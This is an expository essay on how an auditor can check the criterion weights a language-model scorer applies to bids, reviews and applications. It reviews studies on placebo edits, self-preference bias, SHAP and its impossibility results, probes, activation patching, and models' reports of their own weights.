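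Grant proposals gave similar results. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) damaged six real proposals to a British research council in 42 ways, such as inflating the budget or removing key staff. Reviews from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, identified 21.2% of the faults. The detection rate was highest when the call's aims no longer matched the proposal (41%) and lowest for unclear writing (6%).

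These rates aren't weights, because they measure how often a review mentions a fault, not how far the score falls. Thorne and colleagues also measured how repeatable the scores were. When the model read a whole proposal at once, only 14% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between versions, and the rest came from running the same text again. Reviewing the proposal in sections raised the share reflecting real differences to 50%. An auditor who had the model read whole proposals and scored each version only once would mostly be measuring noise.

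### What the experts have to confirm

The experts have to establish how much each edit changed the target criterion and that it changed nothing else. Published studies usually check only part of this.

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, had a language model worsen 26 strong exam essays on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained graders compared each of the 104 altered essays with its original, and both identified the intended criterion every time. The intended change was therefore recognisable, but Huang and colleagues point out that other things may have changed too. One essay that should have had only worse spelling and punctuation also lost the capital letters at the start of its sentences, which might affect its grammar mark.

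Dycke and Gurevych's checkers judged that 90.2% of the sampled edits damaged the paper's soundness and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal, so about one edit in five changed more than it had to. The checkers saw the edits highlighted, and people who know where to look will judge a flaw to be more serious than a panel reading the whole document would.

Blind marking on every criterion avoids this, but human experts are prone to halo effects too. A better cleaning plan may earn a few extra points for sustainability even though the text about sustainability hasn't changed. One remedy is to have different experts mark different criteria, with each expert reading only the relevant sections.

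### Rewriting twice

Writing hundreds of edits by hand is slow, so most researchers have a language model do it. Models tend to tidy up the rest of the text too, even when told not to. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) works around this by having the model rewrite the text twice and comparing the two rewrites.

They tested it on film reviews scored by a reward model, which grades a chatbot's answers during training. They measured the effect of starting a review with a vowel, which shouldn't matter, and added typos to the reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. The rewriting model changed its opening to a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points. When the model rewrote its own version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Neither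 rewrite had typos, so comparing them gave the correct difference of zero.

An auditor can do the same with a bid. A model rewrites a weak plan as a strong one, then rewrites the strong version as a weak one. The auditor compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original.

Reber and colleagues prove that rewriting twice works if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and simply add to the score. Corrected typos meet the first condition well. Length probably doesn't, because a model adds detail when it strengthens a plan and removes it when it weakens one. The two rewrites then differ in length as well as quality, and rewriting twice doesn't help. The experts still have to check both versions.

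### Edits by a model related to the scorer

A scorer may also prefer a language model's prose because it resembles the scorer's own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones by people, even after controls for quality. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found that preference in 67% to 82% of comparisons.

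They then ran a much larger test of their own. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10, producing 414,000 evaluations. When the scoring models were given only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate. Letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below that average. When the scoring models were also given the CV, Gemini's advantage shrank to 0.12.

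Self-preference varied a lot between models. With the CV included, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference. In the worst pairing of writers, about two of 25 strong candidates fell behind weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Each model also chose which of the candidate's strengths to mention, so this isn't a pure test of style.

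If Gemini both strengthens a plan and scores it, part of the gain may come from Gemini's prose and inflate the estimated weight for quality. The auditor should have a person or an unrelated model write the edits. Having the same writer reword both versions can also help, because any bias toward that writer's style then affects both scores.

### Confident prose and fluent prose

The most informative placebo test so far comes from peer review. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four ways. One version imitated native English and another non-native English, both grammatically correct. A third stated the same findings more confidently, and a fourth added hedges such as "appears to" and "may". Six language models then reviewed every version and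 rated it from 1 to 10.

Native-sounding English made almost no difference to the ratings. Confidence did:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
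| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

The confident and hedged versions differ by 0.14 to 0.78 rating points. That is 1.6 to 8.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, where half a point decides the example tender.

The first column suggests that the reviewers mainly mark down hedging, although Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that they reward confident rhetoric. All six reviewers rated the hedged version below the original, but only two rated the confident version significantly above it. The hedged versions were also rather extreme, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals.

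Gemini's row shows why both versions should come from the same writer. Gemini rated both rewrites at least half a point below the original, and the gap between the rewrites was smaller than that drop. An auditor who compared only the original with the confident rewrite would conclude that confidence lowers the score. The rewriting instructions also required removing every reference to an appendix, which may explain some of the drop.

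Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that the test could detect a preference for native English by telling the reviewers to give style substantial weight. GPT-5.5 then rated the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. This is a good control for an auditor to copy. The control failed for Qwen and GLM, whose ratings showed no significant preference even with the instruction, so the earlier finding of no preference in those two models is weak evidence that they have none.

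### When polish is part of quality

A placebo edit assumes that the edited feature should have no weight, but people disagree about whether polish should have any. Dycke and Gurevych treat language mistakes as neutral because they don't affect whether an argument is sound. Thorne and colleagues count clarity as one of six parts of a proposal's quality. They took these six parts from the funder's assessment process, and experienced reviewers had complained to them about dense passages and unexplained acronyms.

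Both are right about their own criterion. A spelling mistake doesn't make an experiment unsound, but a funder can reasonably mark down a proposal that its reviewers can't follow. In a tender, whether clear writing should count depends on the published call. It should raise the score if the call awards points for a clear method statement, but not if the only criteria are staffing and response times.

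Even when polish counts, it should count only under the criterion that covers it. The reviewers in *Style over Substance?* also marked soundness, significance, evidence and clarity separately. Native-sounding English raised the clarity marks given by four of the six models and left the other three marks largely unchanged, as it should with a careful human reviewer. Confident wording raised the marks for soundness, significance and evidence from all six models, although the experiments in the papers were the same.

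Many calls say only "quality of the plan", and the auditor then needs a number to argue about. For any edit,

excess = change in score − Σ wᵢ × (change in the experts' mark on criterion i)

where wᵢ is the prescribed weight. Suppose clearer prose raises the model's total by 3 points, and experts who follow the call give the clearer version 2 more points on quality. One point of the rise is lawful (0.5 × 2) and the other two are excess. For a true placebo the experts' marks don't change, so the whole rise is excess. The disagreement about polish then becomes a disagreement about how the experts should mark, which the buyer can settle before anyone runs the model.

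Even if polish in a bid predicts good cleaning, it is still a proxy, and its predictive value doesn't make rewarding it lawful, because bidders compete on the criteria in the call. A firm that takes care over its bid may also take care over its work, but polish is weaker evidence of this than it was when good prose took effort. Pagan and colleagues cite an analysis of applications on Freelancer.com, a site for contract work, in which AI-written applications had become "cheap talk" and employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often.

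Hedging is harder to classify than grammar. A buyer can enforce "we will replace absent staff within two hours" but not "we would aim to". A researcher can call that a difference in style, but an auditor of tenders has to count it as a change in the plan, so a placebo edit must leave every commitment as firm as it was.

### Conjoint designs

Testing one feature at a time gets slow when there are many, and it misses combinations. In a conjoint experiment, the researcher varies several attributes at once and estimates the effect of each. Political scientists use the design a lot, as *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains, and usually report the average marginal component effect. For an attribute with two values, this is

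effect = average over all combinations of the other attributes of (score with the attribute − score without it)

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, varied gender, race, age, citizenship and education in short descriptions of applicants for loans, jobs and flats. Using every combination gave 2⁵ = 32 profiles for each setting. Eighteen models rated every profile ten times, for 17,280 ratings. In hiring, a degree added 2.13 points out of 100, being Black rather than white added 1.14, being a woman added 0.37, and being old took away 0.38. The average hiring rating was 94.68, and 14% of ratings were 100, so a good attribute had little room to raise the rating.

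The prompts described each applicant outright, as in "a young White man", which real applications seldom do. Chupilkin notes that other audits, which signalled race through names, found that models disadvantaged Black applicants. So how a text conveys a feature can matter as much as the feature itself. An auditor testing incumbency should try both a plain statement that the firm holds the contract and the subtler signs found in real bids.

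For a tender, the auditor could write two versions of each of six parts of a bid: the plan, the price, the environmental record, the polish, the length and the signs of incumbency. Combining them in every possible way gives 64 bids, and the auditor can estimate each part's effect by comparing the 32 bids that have one version with the 32 that have the other. The auditor can also test whether one part changes the effect of another. Suppose polish has a weight of 0.3 for newcomers and none for incumbents. Its average effect is 0.15 if half the bids come from newcomers but 0.03 if a tenth do, so the auditor should report the two groups separately.

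The main risk is that a bid assembled from parts won't make sense. It may promise twelve cleaners in the plan and charge for eight, and the model would be right to mark it down, so someone has to read all 64 bids. Another risk is that the effect of one oddly phrased passage could be mistaken for an effect of incumbency. *Beyond the Name* (2026) guarded against this in 620 versions of 20 résumés. Everything before the closing section was byte-for-byte identical across versions of a résumé, and the study used two independently written closing passages for each cultural background at each level of subtlety.

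### Influence through permitted features

Changing a bidder's name tests only whether the model uses the name. A model could ignore the name and still favour the incumbent through features it is allowed to read. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) give the example of redlining in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*. American lenders left race out of their decisions but used postcodes, which reveal race in a segregated city.

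Their method works on models that take a table of features. It alters the other features just enough that nobody could use them to guess the hidden one, then runs the model again without retraining it. Suppose one column in the example tender counts a bidder's reference sites in the region. The typical incumbent has eight and the typical newcomer two. The method gives both the midpoint, five, and does the same at every other rank within the two groups. The order within each group survives, but the column no longer shows who the incumbent is. After altering all the columns this way, Adler and colleagues define the influence as the fall in accuracy:

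indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

For a model trained on past awards, accuracy means agreement with the old panels, which may have favoured incumbents. An auditor would do better to compare scores before and after the change. If each reference site adds one point to the total, incumbents typically lead by six points before and by none after. The method alters one column at a time, so several columns in combination may still reveal who the incumbent is. Marx, Phillips and Friedler (2019), in *Disentangling Influence*, later developed a way to identify which features carry the influence, for a single applicant or for all applicants together.

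The auditor can use this measure to choose which features to test with paired edits, but a large indirect influence doesn't prove that the model broke the rule. If the call awards points for regional experience, incumbents will lawfully score higher on it, and the six points may be what the buyer asked for.

The auditor can remove the signs of incumbency from a written bid in stages: first the firm's name, then mentions of the current contract, then the buyer's in-house jargon. The experts mark each version, and the model scores it. If the model's score drops by five points only when the auditor removes the jargon, and the experts' marks stay the same, the model has been using the jargon as a proxy for incumbency.

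## Look inside the model: attributions, probes and interventions

Paired edits can show that a model rewards in-house jargon, but not how the jargon gets into the score. To find that out, an auditor has to examine the model itself. The methods for doing so need different amounts of access:

| Method | Access it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Scores for any input the auditor chooses | How one bid's score divides among its inputs |
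| Reading the formula | The fitted model, if it is simple enough | The weights themselves |
| Probes | The model's internal numbers as it reads a bid | What information the model holds |
| Ablation and patching | The ability to change those numbers during a run | What information the score depends on |

Probes and interventions work only on models whose files the auditor can run. Suppliers of the strongest commercial language models do not release those files, so they would have to run the tests for the auditor.

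### SHAP and how to get back to the weight

SHAP, the most popular attribution method, divides up the score of a single bid in the way that Shapley effects divide up the variance of many. Let v(J) be the model's average score when the inputs in the set J keep this bid's values and the rest take values from other bids. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the attribution φᵢ as the average rise in v when input i joins the set, taken over every order of the inputs. The attributions add up to the difference between the bid's score and the average score. If the model is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, and the attribution is simply

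φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ)

Suppose the average bid in the example tender scores 70 on quality, 70 on price and 60 on sustainability, for a total of 68. Bid A scores 80, 60 and 70, so its attributions are +5 for quality, −3 for price and +2 for sustainability. They add up to 4, the difference between Bid A's total of 72 and the average of 68. A bid that scores 70 on quality would get an attribution of zero for quality, even though quality has half the weight.

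The auditor recovers the weight by dividing the attribution by the bid's distance from the mean. For Bid A's quality, that is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. With many bids, it is easier to plot the attributions against the sub-scores and measure the slope. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* does this for a linear regression and recovers the coefficient. It also shows that for an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, the plot reproduces the curves. The plot would therefore expose the model that ignores quality above 80, because the line would go flat there.

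SHAP users often rank the inputs by the average size of their attributions, ignoring the signs. An auditor shouldn't read these averages as weights, because they also depend on how much the bids vary on each criterion. In the earlier tender with similar plans and very different prices, the standard deviations were 4 for quality, 20 for price and 10 for sustainability. A lawful model's attributions there would be roughly 20% quality, 60% price and 20% sustainability.

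The auditor should also check which version of SHAP the software uses. The version above fills in the other inputs with values from randomly chosen bids, so the simple formula holds for a weighted sum even when criteria are correlated. Another version uses only bids that match the bid being explained on the inputs already fixed, and the formula then holds only if the inputs are independent. This second version can assign points to a criterion the model ignores. In the earlier model, which ignores sustainability and gives its weight to quality, a bid 10 points above average on both criteria gets 3.85 points for quality and 3.15 for sustainability when the two correlate at 0.9.

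### Impossibility results and the replies to them

Attributions become harder to interpret when criteria interact. The earlier model, for example, counts price only when quality is at least 50. If sub-scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a bid with 40 on quality and 80 on price gets a price attribution of +2.25, although no change in its price could alter its total. In a plot of the price attributions, the points would fall on two lines, and the auditor could infer that price interacts with something. But the lines would have slopes of 0.225 and 0.075, while the true slopes are 0.3 and 0.

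Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such failures are general. Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the gap between the score and a baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. For moderately flexible models, including neural networks, any such method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

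This happens because SHAP averages over inputs far from the bid in question, and a flexible model can behave differently near that bid. For the model that ignores quality above 80, SHAP attributes +16 to a quality mark of 95, even though a plan marked 93 or 97 would get exactly the same total. The theorem does not apply to linear models because their slopes are the same everywhere. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out, as the slope tests do.

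Later work has mostly asked when attributions can still be useful. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the score alone does not. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees (models that reach a score through a chain of yes-or-no questions) unless the length of the chain is limited. Without that limit, it is uninformative even for additive models built from trees. SHAP correctly reports how much a bid's quality mark contributed to its score, but the contribution could jump between that mark and the next. An auditor therefore needs some evidence that the model is simple before generalising from attributions.

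*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a more pessimistic result for simple models, where attribution can fail with a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the score to groups of features, but this can't determine how the weight divides within a group. A regression on collinear criteria has the same limit.

Correlated features also make attributions unstable when a developer retrains the model. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), SHAP can rank income as the top driver in about half of 20 retrained models and the debt-to-income ratio in the other half. SHAP may well be right each time, because equally accurate models can rely on either of two features that carry nearly the same information. An auditor who has checked one version therefore knows little about the weights in the next.

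*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of many publications that relied on SHAP, while *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes repairing SHAP with a new definition. The blog post defends imperfect methods as long as they do more good than harm, and reports that several of them used together usually give a coherent picture.

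An auditor of a model with three numerical inputs can measure the slopes directly with four runs and so avoid this argument. SHAP is more useful for a model with 200 inputs, where it can help the auditor choose which ten to test first. People can also deliberately make attributions misleading, so the auditor should calculate them independently of the supplier.

When a language model scores whole bids, its inputs are words or passages. SHAP might attribute four points to a paragraph about staffing, but that doesn't show whether the points came from the staffing plan or the confident prose. The auditor still needs paired edits to separate the two.

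### Models that an auditor can read directly

Some researchers would avoid after-the-fact explanations and instead use a model simple enough to read. Günther and colleagues cite a 2019 call by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin to stop using such explanations because they can be "misleading and often wrong".

If an additive model takes the sub-scores as inputs and its curves are straight lines, the slopes are the weights. If a curve bends, the weight changes along the scale, and the auditor can see where. Many programs divide each input by its standard deviation before fitting. In that case, the auditor has to divide each printed coefficient by the same standard deviation to recover the weight.

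A concept bottleneck model extends this idea to text. Its first part reads the bid and scores it on named concepts, such as quality and sustainability, and its second part combines those scores, often with a weighted sum. This keeps the scoring separate inside one trained system, and the auditor can read the weights off the second part. These are the true weights only if the concept scores measure what their names suggest.

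Training can undermine this. Suppose a developer fixes the second part at 50/30/20, which looks correct, and then trains the whole model to reproduce old awards in which incumbents got 6 points too many. The fixed formula can't add those 6 points, so training raises incumbents' concept scores instead. It could raise their quality scores by 12 (0.5 × 12 = 6) or their sustainability scores by 30 (0.2 × 30 = 6). Researchers call this leakage, because a concept score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept.

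The developer can remove the training pressure that makes concept scores leak by training each one only on marks for that criterion, given by assessors who didn't know who wrote the bid, and never on the awards. A score can still pick up a proxy, such as polished writing, if it helps to predict the marks. So the auditor still has to test the concept scores with the same placebo edits as any other sub-score, even if the rest of the model is easy to interpret.

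### What a probe can and can't show

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe is a small model that predicts some property of the text from a weighted sum of these activations. An auditor could record the activations for 200 bids, train a probe on 150 of them to predict whether the bidder is the incumbent, and test it on the other 50. If the probe predicts well on those 50, the activations contain information about incumbency.

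Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, did this with two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, as they scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. They recorded the activations just before each model gave its score and used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. They picked out the features that were more common in summaries that experts had rated well, or in those the experts had rated badly, and trained probes on these features to predict the experts' ratings. The table shows agreement with the experts on 320 other summaries, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance:

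| Criterion | Gemma's score | Probe on Gemma | Qwen's score | Probe on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, although both relevance gains were within the margin of error. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings, so Haldar and colleagues fitted the models' scores to the ratings too, but a gap remained. The dramatic fluency results may partly reflect a badly chosen rubric, which asked for text without formatting problems when all the summaries were in lower case.

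Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that linear probes consistently outperformed models' written judgements across four model families and six datasets. So a model can contain better information about a criterion than its score reflects. If a model scores sustainability inaccurately but a probe predicts it accurately from the model's activations, this suggests that the relevant information was in the model but did not reach the score.

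Haldar and colleagues also found that the informative features differed between criteria. In Gemma, different criteria shared 62% of these features, while two halves of the data for the same criterion shared 86%. In Qwen, the figures were 40% and 83%. This counts against the idea that these models form only one general impression of a text. But an auditor can't simply look up the feature for "coherence", because the published descriptions of Gemma's features mention numbers and code.

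A successful probe shows that the model holds the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a model might have only two activations, one that tracks quality and one that tracks incumbency, and compute its score as 0.5 times the first plus zero times the second. A probe would detect incumbency perfectly, even though incumbency would have no effect on any score. Real models hold much information about a text, such as its language and its author's spelling conventions, and most of it may not matter to a given score. Haldar and colleagues point out that their own evidence is correlational for this reason. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since the model may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

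Probes can still help an auditor look for proxies. The firm's name and its references to the current contract make incumbency easy to detect, so the auditor should remove both and train the probe again. If the probe can still detect incumbency, other signs of it remain in the text, and the auditor can look for them in the bids that the probe classifies most confidently.

### Ablation and activation patching

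To find out whether a model uses some information, the tester has to change the activations and see whether the score moves. In ablation, the tester switches off part of the model, for example by setting its output to zero. In activation patching, the tester runs the model on two versions of a text and copies activations from one run into the other. The usual measure is

effect = (patched − damaged) ÷ (original − damaged)

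Suppose a bid scores 74 and a version with a damaged plan scores 66. The tester runs the damaged version with one layer's activations copied from the original, and the score rises to 72. The effect is (72 − 66) ÷ (74 − 66) = 0.75, so those activations account for three-quarters of the difference.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to five open models and five judging tasks to explain why a model's judgement can change with the form of the answer. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two matching sentences at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The models used shared components in the middle and later layers for both kinds of answer, then separate components for each kind. The inconsistency seemed to arise in the separate components. A buyer who switches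 from marks out of 100 to grades should therefore repeat the weight tests, even if the model and criteria stay the same.

Switching off the shared components destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it generally harmed factual knowledge no more than switching off the same number of random components. But it cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, so these components evidently affect more than judging.

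### Themis and Prometheus

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how Themis and Prometheus, two open models trained specifically to grade text, arrive at a rating from 1 to 5. They had GPT-4o insert single errors into summaries of news articles. Four kinds of error, such as a wrong tense, affected readability, and four others, such as a swapped name, affected accuracy. For each kind, they patched activations in 200 pairs of summaries.

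Both models worked in two stages. Up to about layer 15 of 32, attention (the mechanism that moves information between words) compared the summary with the article and carried the result to the end of the prompt. The later layers turned that result into a rating. Vasava and Jiang also converted the activations at each layer into a rating, as if the model had stopped there. Almost no rating was visible until a sharp change at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The depths were the same for a second set of summaries in a different style.

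Switching off attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism, one at a time showed that a disproportionate share of the influential ones in Themis were in layers 10 and 11. Some lowered the rating in response to the error, and others kept it higher. Most of this mechanism existed before Themis was trained as a judge. Llama-3-8B, the general model that developers built Themis from, had similar routes for the information and reached a rating only two layers later than Themis.

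Themis's final ratings were 2 out of 5 for swapped names and reversed meanings, 4 for wrong tenses and 3 for all other errors. This ranking of errors by severity is the closest the study comes to a set of weights, but it can be read from the ratings without examining the model's internals.

The patching results don't measure the weights, because the formula cancels them out. Suppose damage to a plan lowers its quality score by 20 points. The total score falls by 10 if quality has a weight of 0.5, and by 2 if the weight is 0.1. A patch that restores half of the loss has an effect of 0.5 in both cases. Patching shows where the information travels in the model, but the weight is found in the fall in the total score, which is the formula's denominator.

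Vasava and Jiang also kept only the pairs in which the error changed the rating. That makes sense for tracing a mechanism, but an auditor is at least as interested in the errors that the model ignored. If a model gives sustainability no weight, errors in the sustainability section won't change the score, and this method would discard all of those pairs.

### Karvonen and Marks: removing bias from hiring decisions

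The study closest to an auditor's problem is a hiring experiment, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). It gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender and told the models not to discriminate. With short, simple instructions, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Every significant gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

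Removing the names didn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. The models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) over those from mostly white ones (Georgetown and Emory). Race never appeared in the models' stated reasons.

They then edited the activations of four open models. From a separate set of artificial examples, they calculated the average activations for Black and for white candidates at each layer. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u. For each activation vector v, the edit is

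v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the vector's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 along this direction and the other averages 1, the edit moves every vector to 2 along it and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for gender. Bias fell below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%.

The edit also removed most of the gap in interview rates between colleges, although it came from examples that didn't involve colleges. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, so the gap alone couldn't show which of these had mattered. Because the edit was aimed at race, its effect is good evidence that the college was acting as a proxy for race.

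An auditor could test for incumbency in the same way, but should calculate the direction from pairs of bids that have the same plan, one with signs of incumbency and one without. A direction calculated from the average activations for real incumbents and newcomers would also reflect the incumbents' better plans, so the edit would remove some lawful credit for quality. Repeating the test with a random direction is also worthwhile, because any change to the activations might move the scores a little.

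A buyer who kept such an edit in place permanently would be using a new scoring model. The edit may also have changed the criterion weights, so the auditor would have to test them again. The loss of general ability was small for most of the models, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

### Using internals in an audit

No published study seems to have recovered numerical criterion weights from a language model's internals, though the search was limited and could have missed one. Cao and colleagues inferred their judges' weights from the verdicts, and the indices Cyberey and colleagues calculated for university admissions are shares of variance rather than weights.

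An auditor could measure the weight on quality without looking inside the model, by having it score pairs of bids that experts have marked 20 points apart on quality. Trying to measure the weight by intervention would take more steps. The auditor would have to find a direction for quality in the model's activations, establish how far along it is equivalent to 20 points, move the activations that far and measure the change in the total. The obvious way to establish the distance is to compare the activations for those same pairs of bids.

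Internal methods are more useful before and after the weight tests. Beforehand, probes and attributions can suggest proxies that nobody had thought of. Suppose SHAP attributes three points of a bid's score to its header, which contains only a reference number. The auditor might discover that the buyer issues such numbers to existing suppliers, and could then swap the numbers between bids to see whether the scores change.

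When a model fails the test, probes and patching can help explain why. Suppose it gives sustainability a weight of 5 instead of 20. If a probe can't find the environmental record in the activations, the model may not be picking it up from the text, and the supplier could try moving that section or scoring it in a separate call. If the probe finds the record but patching the relevant activations hardly changes the score, the model has the information but barely uses it. The supplier could then change the instructions or apply the weights outside the model. After any of these changes, the auditor has to repeat the paired edits to check whether sustainability now has a weight of 20.

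## Ask the model which weights it used

An agency that has to defend a score will probably offer the model's own explanation rather than probes or patched activations, because a language model can generate reasons for a score and will list its criterion weights when prompted.

In the example tender, an answer of "50, 30 and 20" is very weak evidence that the model used those weights. A holistic scorer has the numbers in its instructions, so a model that rewards polish can copy them as easily as a lawful one. Suppose that lawful models report 50/30/20 in 98% of cases and unlawful ones in 95%. An auditor who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model was lawful should raise that to only 50.8% (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.95)).

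The model's answer is more useful if it reflects information about the criterion weights it used beyond what the prompt states, and there is decent evidence that such answers sometimes do.

### Reporting weights that no text stated

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary shoppers. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The shopper preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The models saw 50 of these choices per shopper, but the weights never appeared in the training data.

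The researchers then gave the models new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models had learned. These correlated with the random targets at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

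The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They couldn't infer the weights from their own choices either, because each question had its own conversation. When the original models, without the fine-tuning, answered the same questions, their reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

After a second round of training on accurate reports for half of the shoppers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose for 100 new shoppers for whom no training had instilled any weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

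An audit can't easily reproduce these controls. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a self-report counts as introspection only if it depends on something the model couldn't have got from its input. They re-examined two earlier studies in which models predicted labels based on their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well. If the prompt states the weights as 50/30/20, the model's report fails this condition because the model could have taken them from the prompt. The auditor could delete the weights before asking, but would then be questioning a different scorer from the one that marked the bids.

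### Introspection or cached self-knowledge

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know how their models produced the reports, which could come from introspection or cached self-knowledge. With introspection, the model gets the weights from the process that makes its decisions. With cached self-knowledge, fine-tuning teaches the model to decide by certain weights and separately stores a fact about what those weights are. The report can then be correct even though the decision process plays no part in producing it.

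This matters to an auditor because a cached fact can go out of date. Suppose a model learned to give price a weight of 30, and something in this year's instructions raises it to 45. Introspection would detect the change, but the cached fact would still be 30.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, where they could examine the internals. Their 32-billion-parameter model learned to follow the weights long before it could report them:

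| Stage of training | Learned weights against targets | Reported weights against learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

So a supplier could stop training at a point where the model decides well but misreports the weights it used, and its decisions would not reveal this. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters followed the weights well, but their reports were worse than guessing, correlating negatively with the weights they used. Atkinson and colleagues have no explanation for this.

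They also tested whether the models' decisions and reports share a cause. For 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, they estimated which of the internal numbers added by training mattered for decisions and which mattered for reports. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This is some evidence that accurate reports draw on the same information as the decisions. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a buyer, who has only one model, can't use this method to certify it.

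### How good is a correlation of 0.75?

It is close to what people achieve. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then asked how much weight they gave each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights fitted to their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. People knew their own weights better than older policy-capturing research suggested, and the correlations for homes were far above the 0.44 that 147 decision scientists had predicted.

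About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, and a single attribute is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People also did better than paid observers who had seen all of their choices, so they weren't just inferring their weights from those choices. But individuals ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and no measured trait, including how insightful people thought they were, reliably predicted who was accurate.

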